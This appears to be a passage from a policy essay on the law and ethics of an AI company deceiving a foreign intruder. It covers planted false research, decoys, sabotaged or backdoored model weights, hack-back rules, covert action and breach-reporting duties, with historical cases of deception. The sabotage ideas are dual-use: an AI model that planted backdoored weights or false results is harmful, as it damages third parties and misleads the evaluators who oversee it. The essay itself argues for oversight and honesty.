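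The legal risk of a planted file depends on what it does on the intruder's computer. A false memo does nothing there. A document that alerts the company when somebody opens it is probably a small risk, because the thief's own software sends the request. The model file that NVIDIA proposed is harder to judge, since it runs the company's code on the thief's machine. A file that searched the thief's disk or erased the stolen copy would be much harder to defend. The machine might also belong to somebody innocent, because intruders often work through hijacked computers, and a file meant to wipe a spy's disk could then destroy a dentist's records.

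This law doesn't clearly cover doctored research. If a rival follows a false recipe and trains a useless model, its computers have done what its engineers told them to do, so it is hard to say what the company damaged. Weights with a backdoor that made other software fail would be closer to the kind of damage the law covers. In both cases the thief copied the file, so a court would also have to decide whether the company had transmitted it. The theft probably wouldn't win the company much sympathy if the people it hurt were the rival's customers. Those customers could sue the company even if prosecutors didn't bring charges.

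### The 2026 programme for hacking back

The United States recently loosened its ban on "hacking back", or attacking one's attacker, but the change offers little to an AI company with a foreign spy on its servers. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026), another law firm's alert, explains that the law had historically barred companies from hacking back. On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), which allows vetted companies to break into foreign criminals' systems to spy on them or disrupt them.

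These companies act for the government throughout. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must review every operation and approve it in writing before a company acts. They can't approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would count as a use of force under international law. The departments may require a company to set aside at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract. If a company finds that it has targeted an American by mistake, it has to stop and notify the government.

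The programme excludes any group that is part of a foreign government or is wholly directed by one, so an AI company couldn't use it against an intruder it knew to be a foreign intelligence service. But officials will assume that a group is independent unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise, so hackers who rob banks and also sell secrets to a spy service might qualify as criminals. A company would still be unwise to rely on that assumption if it had planted the false research because it thought a state wanted it.

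The memorandum's definition of a "cyber effects operation" includes manipulating or degrading information systems and the information on them. Doctored technology, such as a stolen file designed to make a rival's computers fail, could fit that definition, which suggests that officials would see it as needing their approval. Under the memorandum, companies may still carry out other defensive work that is already lawful, presumably including decoys.

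The directors had 60 days, until 11 October, to write the programme's procedures. Four days after that deadline, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that payment and protections for the companies remained unresolved. CSIS, a Washington think tank, had already complained in *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* that the memorandum lacked key details. In *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, Bailey (2026) doubted that executives at companies large enough to matter would accept such ill-defined legal and operational risks. That doubt applies to the leading AI companies, and the programme would not even let them act against the intruders they fear most.

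### When the president has to approve

A government operation against a foreign state would rest on other legal powers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective and intelligence work by American law enforcement and intelligence agencies. An agency may still need the president's approval if the operation counts as covert action, which federal law defines as government activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the government's role.

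The president must sign a written finding that a covert action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding must name the agencies taking part, and it can't authorise them to violate the Constitution or a federal statute. The president must also inform the intelligence committees of Congress, normally before the operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit this notice to eight congressional leaders.

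The definition of covert action excludes traditional counterintelligence and activities whose main purpose is to gather intelligence. Watching an intruder in a decoy, or feeding it just enough to learn what its superiors want, would therefore probably not need a finding. An operation designed to set back another country's AI industry by a year looks much more like covert action. Government lawyers could reply that giving false documents to a spy is one of the most traditional forms of counterintelligence, citing the Double-Cross System. I expect the operation's purpose to matter more than its technique, but the purpose can change during the operation.

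The same law forbids covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion, policies or media. Because the ban depends on intent, it might not cover a false research result that reached an American newspaper by accident.

### Duties to report the intruder

A company that leaves an intruder in place may have to tell a regulator or its investors. Four sets of rules matter most to a large AI developer. The table gives California's SB 53 as enacted in 2025 and New York's RAISE Act as passed by the legislature in June 2025.

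| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury; certain other safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's emergency services office; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police |
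| RAISE Act | Theft of weights or unauthorised access to them, if it provides evidence of an increased risk of critical harm; certain other safety incidents | 72 hours | New York state officials |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident, such as a death or a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
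| US securities rules | A cybersecurity incident that the company judges material to investors | Four business days after that judgement | The public |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, while keeping the 72-hour deadline.

If an intruder copied design documents and experiment logs but no weights, the theft would probably not trigger either state law. Even a theft of weights falls outside that part of California's definition if nobody is hurt, a surprisingly narrow rule given what a foreign service might later do with the weights. A company that has signed the European code is more likely to have to report an intrusion, since the code covers serious breaches.

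None of these rules sets a deadline for evicting the intruder, so they conflict more with keeping the operation secret than with watching the intruder. California exempts its reports from public records requests, and a confidential report need not alert anyone. But each report means another office knows about the operation. The EU AI Act also requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models, and a regulator could reasonably ask why the company had left a known spy near the weights.

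The securities rules are harder to reconcile with a deception because they require a public report. Companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission must decide without unreasonable delay whether an incident is material. They can't call an incident immaterial just to keep it quiet, and it would be hard to argue that five months of theft from an AI company's research servers was immaterial.

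The attorney general can postpone the disclosure by 30 days on finding that it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and then by another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, a threat to national security can justify a final 60 days. After these 120 days, the company would need a special order from the commission for any further delay. Watching an intruder for 68 days, as happened at the Office of Personnel Management, would fit within this limit. Planting a false recipe might take too long. If the rival took two months to find and study it, two to test it and three to use it in a large run, the company would have to reveal the breach before the run was over.

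### The missile-defence tests

Even a properly approved operation can mislead the government that approved it. In 1983 and 1984 the US Army ran four tests of an interceptor meant to destroy a missile by colliding with it. The Pentagon planned to make near misses look like hits, so that the Soviet Union would overestimate American missile defences.

In 1993 a newspaper reported that the plan had also fooled Congress. The Los Angeles Times article *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says* relays the claim by scientists on the project that the fourth test was faked to secure hundreds of millions of dollars from Congress. One officer said the programme "wasn't designed to deceive Congress", but thought people had used it improperly. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary at the time of the tests, would neither confirm nor deny that he had approved it.

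Congress asked its audit office, the GAO, to investigate. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) rejected the main allegation. The deception plan had covered the first two tests without affecting their results, and the Pentagon dropped it before the third. Data from the fourth test showed that the interceptor had hit the target and that the collision, not an explosive charge, had destroyed the target. The interceptor had steered by its own infrared sensor, with no beacon on the target to help it. The auditors concluded that the Army had not misrepresented its performance.

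However, the auditors found that the Pentagon had never told Congress about the deception plan, or that it had made the target easier for the infrared sensor to see. They considered the change to the target reasonable, since engineers were unsure how well the sensor would work. But hitting a brightened target is weaker evidence that the interceptor would hit a real missile, and members of Congress couldn't allow for this when they considered the results. Critics feared that the test had helped to justify a $30 billion investment in missile defence.

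Congress did not hear of a faked hit, partly because the plan never affected a test. If the plan had worked in 1983, the Army would have had to either tell Congress that the hit was fake, and risk the Soviets finding out, or let Congress believe it was real. The plan also made a genuine success harder to believe. Ten years after the fourth test, auditors had to go back through its records to establish that its hit was real.

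### The CIA's tainted reports

In the CIA's case the Soviet Union did the deceiving, but the CIA's own officers helped the false material reach American officials. Aldrich Ames, the KGB's spy inside the agency, betrayed its most valuable Soviet agents from 1985 onwards, which allowed the KGB to send the Americans carefully selected material through agents it controlled. John Deutch, the CIA's director, said in his October 1995 *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment* that officials had received some of the agency's most sensitive reports without learning that the CIA knew or suspected the sources were under KGB control.

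The CIA's rules allowed officers to pass on information from double agents if they clearly said where it came from. But Risen reported in *Spy’s Treason Had Far-Reaching Effects On U.S. Foreign Policies* that the agency had identified 35 reports from double agents that lacked a proper warning, and another 60 from agents it had some suspicions about. Three of the 95 went to the president. Over the nearly nine years that Ames was spying, 95 reports would average fewer than one a month, so a busy reader would have had little chance of noticing a pattern.

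The effect on policy is disputed. Senator Arlen Specter said the reports had exaggerated Soviet strength and might have cost billions of dollars in unnecessary weapons. Intelligence officials replied that the Pentagon would never buy a weapon solely because of what a Russian spy had said. Deutch said the effect on some weapons programmes was negligible and on others "measurable, but only on the margin". Government Executive's *Rethinking Intelligence* (1996) quotes him as telling Congress that the resulting overestimates of Russian power "had a substantial role in shaping the debate". Deutch's two statements could both be true, since false information may change a debate about spending without deciding any particular purchase.

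Sources told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that most of the blame for this lay with a handful of officers who prepared reports in the CIA's Soviet division, and officials held one of them responsible for 16 instances. The agency's inspector general also blamed three former directors, who replied that they had no way of knowing, according to the Los Angeles Times opinion article *Of Knowing and Not Knowing*. That is a reasonable defence for a director, but it also describes the problem, which is that the people who knew about the sources were not the ones using the reports.

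Congress didn't learn in time either. Combest (1995), in *Aldrich Ames Spy Case*, reminded the CIA that the law requires it to tell Congress about any "significant intelligence failure", and the CIA admitted it had not done so. This duty is only a partial safeguard against an operation that deceives its own side, because it relies on people inside the operation to report it.

### Who could be misled at a laboratory

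An AI company that plants false research is in a worse position than the CIA in one respect, because it creates the false material itself and puts it where its own people work. Its advantage over the CIA is that it knows exactly which files are false, but this only helps if everyone who relies on those files knows it too.

The company's researchers are the most likely to be misled, but managers can be too. A manager who doesn't know about the operation might read a planted memo describing a promising method as a dead end, then cancel a real project or pass over the person who proposed it. Employees who discover the operation may object to it, and the company can't order all of them to keep quiet. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a substantial danger to the public arising from catastrophic risk, and a doctored model could pose such a danger.

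Investors could be deceived without seeing a planted file. Suppose the intruder's government leaks one of the company's planted memos, which falsely reports a breakthrough, and the company's share price rises. The company could correct the story and end the deception, or stay silent while people buy shares at an inflated price. An executive who answered a question about the memo carelessly could also mislead the market. Employees who knew the memo was false would also have an unfair advantage if they sold their shares.

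Customers are more likely to suffer from the decision to leave the intruder in place. The company may hold their code, contracts or medical questions, and many will have contracts requiring it to report a breach. If a customer asks for evidence of good security during the operation, the company should not give a reassuring answer that its security team knows to be false.

False files could also mislead outside evaluators, who may need to read internal research to judge whether a model is safe. The company could tell them which files are false, but then more people would know the secret. It could remove the files first, but then the evaluators would have to trust the company's selection, which independent evaluation is supposed to avoid. If it said nothing, they might base a safety judgement on an experiment that never happened. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about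 catastrophic risks from a developer's models or how it manages those risks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that let planted results shape a published safety assessment would have trouble using that exception.

Requiring a label on every false file would not be enough. The CIA already had a similar rule, and some of its officers didn't follow it. Deutch responded by setting up a review of sensitive reports, run from outside the division that produced them. A company could similarly give the list of planted files to a lawyer and a board member who have no part in the operation. They would check research summaries, financial filings and material for evaluators before any of it left the company. They would have to keep the list off the network the intruder is reading.

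### Three ways to divide the work

A company can act alone, take advice from the government, or let the government run the operation on the company's systems. Farewell is a precedent for the third option, because American companies helped prepare the altered products.

| Arrangement | What it allows | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| The company alone | Decoys, canary data and false files on its own servers; eviction whenever it chooses | Break into the rival's computers, see what the rival believes, or postpone a securities disclosure by itself |
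| The company with government advice | The same, with help identifying the intruder; the attorney general may postpone a securities disclosure | Give the company an agency's legal powers, or excuse it from other duties to report |
| A government operation using the company's systems | Intelligence from inside the rival's programme, and operations abroad under the government's own powers | Avoid the rules on covert action where they apply, or authorise anyone to mislead investors or evaluators |

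A company can reasonably act alone to detect or briefly delay an intruder. Acting alone is a poor way to damage a rival's research, because the company would bear all the legal risk and get little feedback.

Advice helps most at the start, when the company doesn't know who the intruder is. But an official's encouragement doesn't give the company legal authority. If the company plants a file that damages somebody's computer, it can't assume it is covered by the exemption for government agencies. The company should get any request in writing and ask which law supports it.

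Of the three arrangements, only a government operation could plausibly supply both legal authority to act abroad and feedback from the rival's side. It also takes some control away from the company. Officials might want the company to wait while they watch other victims of the same intruder, or they might be learning a great deal while the company loses its best research. American approval also wouldn't protect the company's staff from prosecution in another country.

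Before the operation starts, the company and the government should therefore agree on who can end it. If the intruder is close to accessing the real weights at two in the morning, the company's security team has to be able to evict it without asking anyone.
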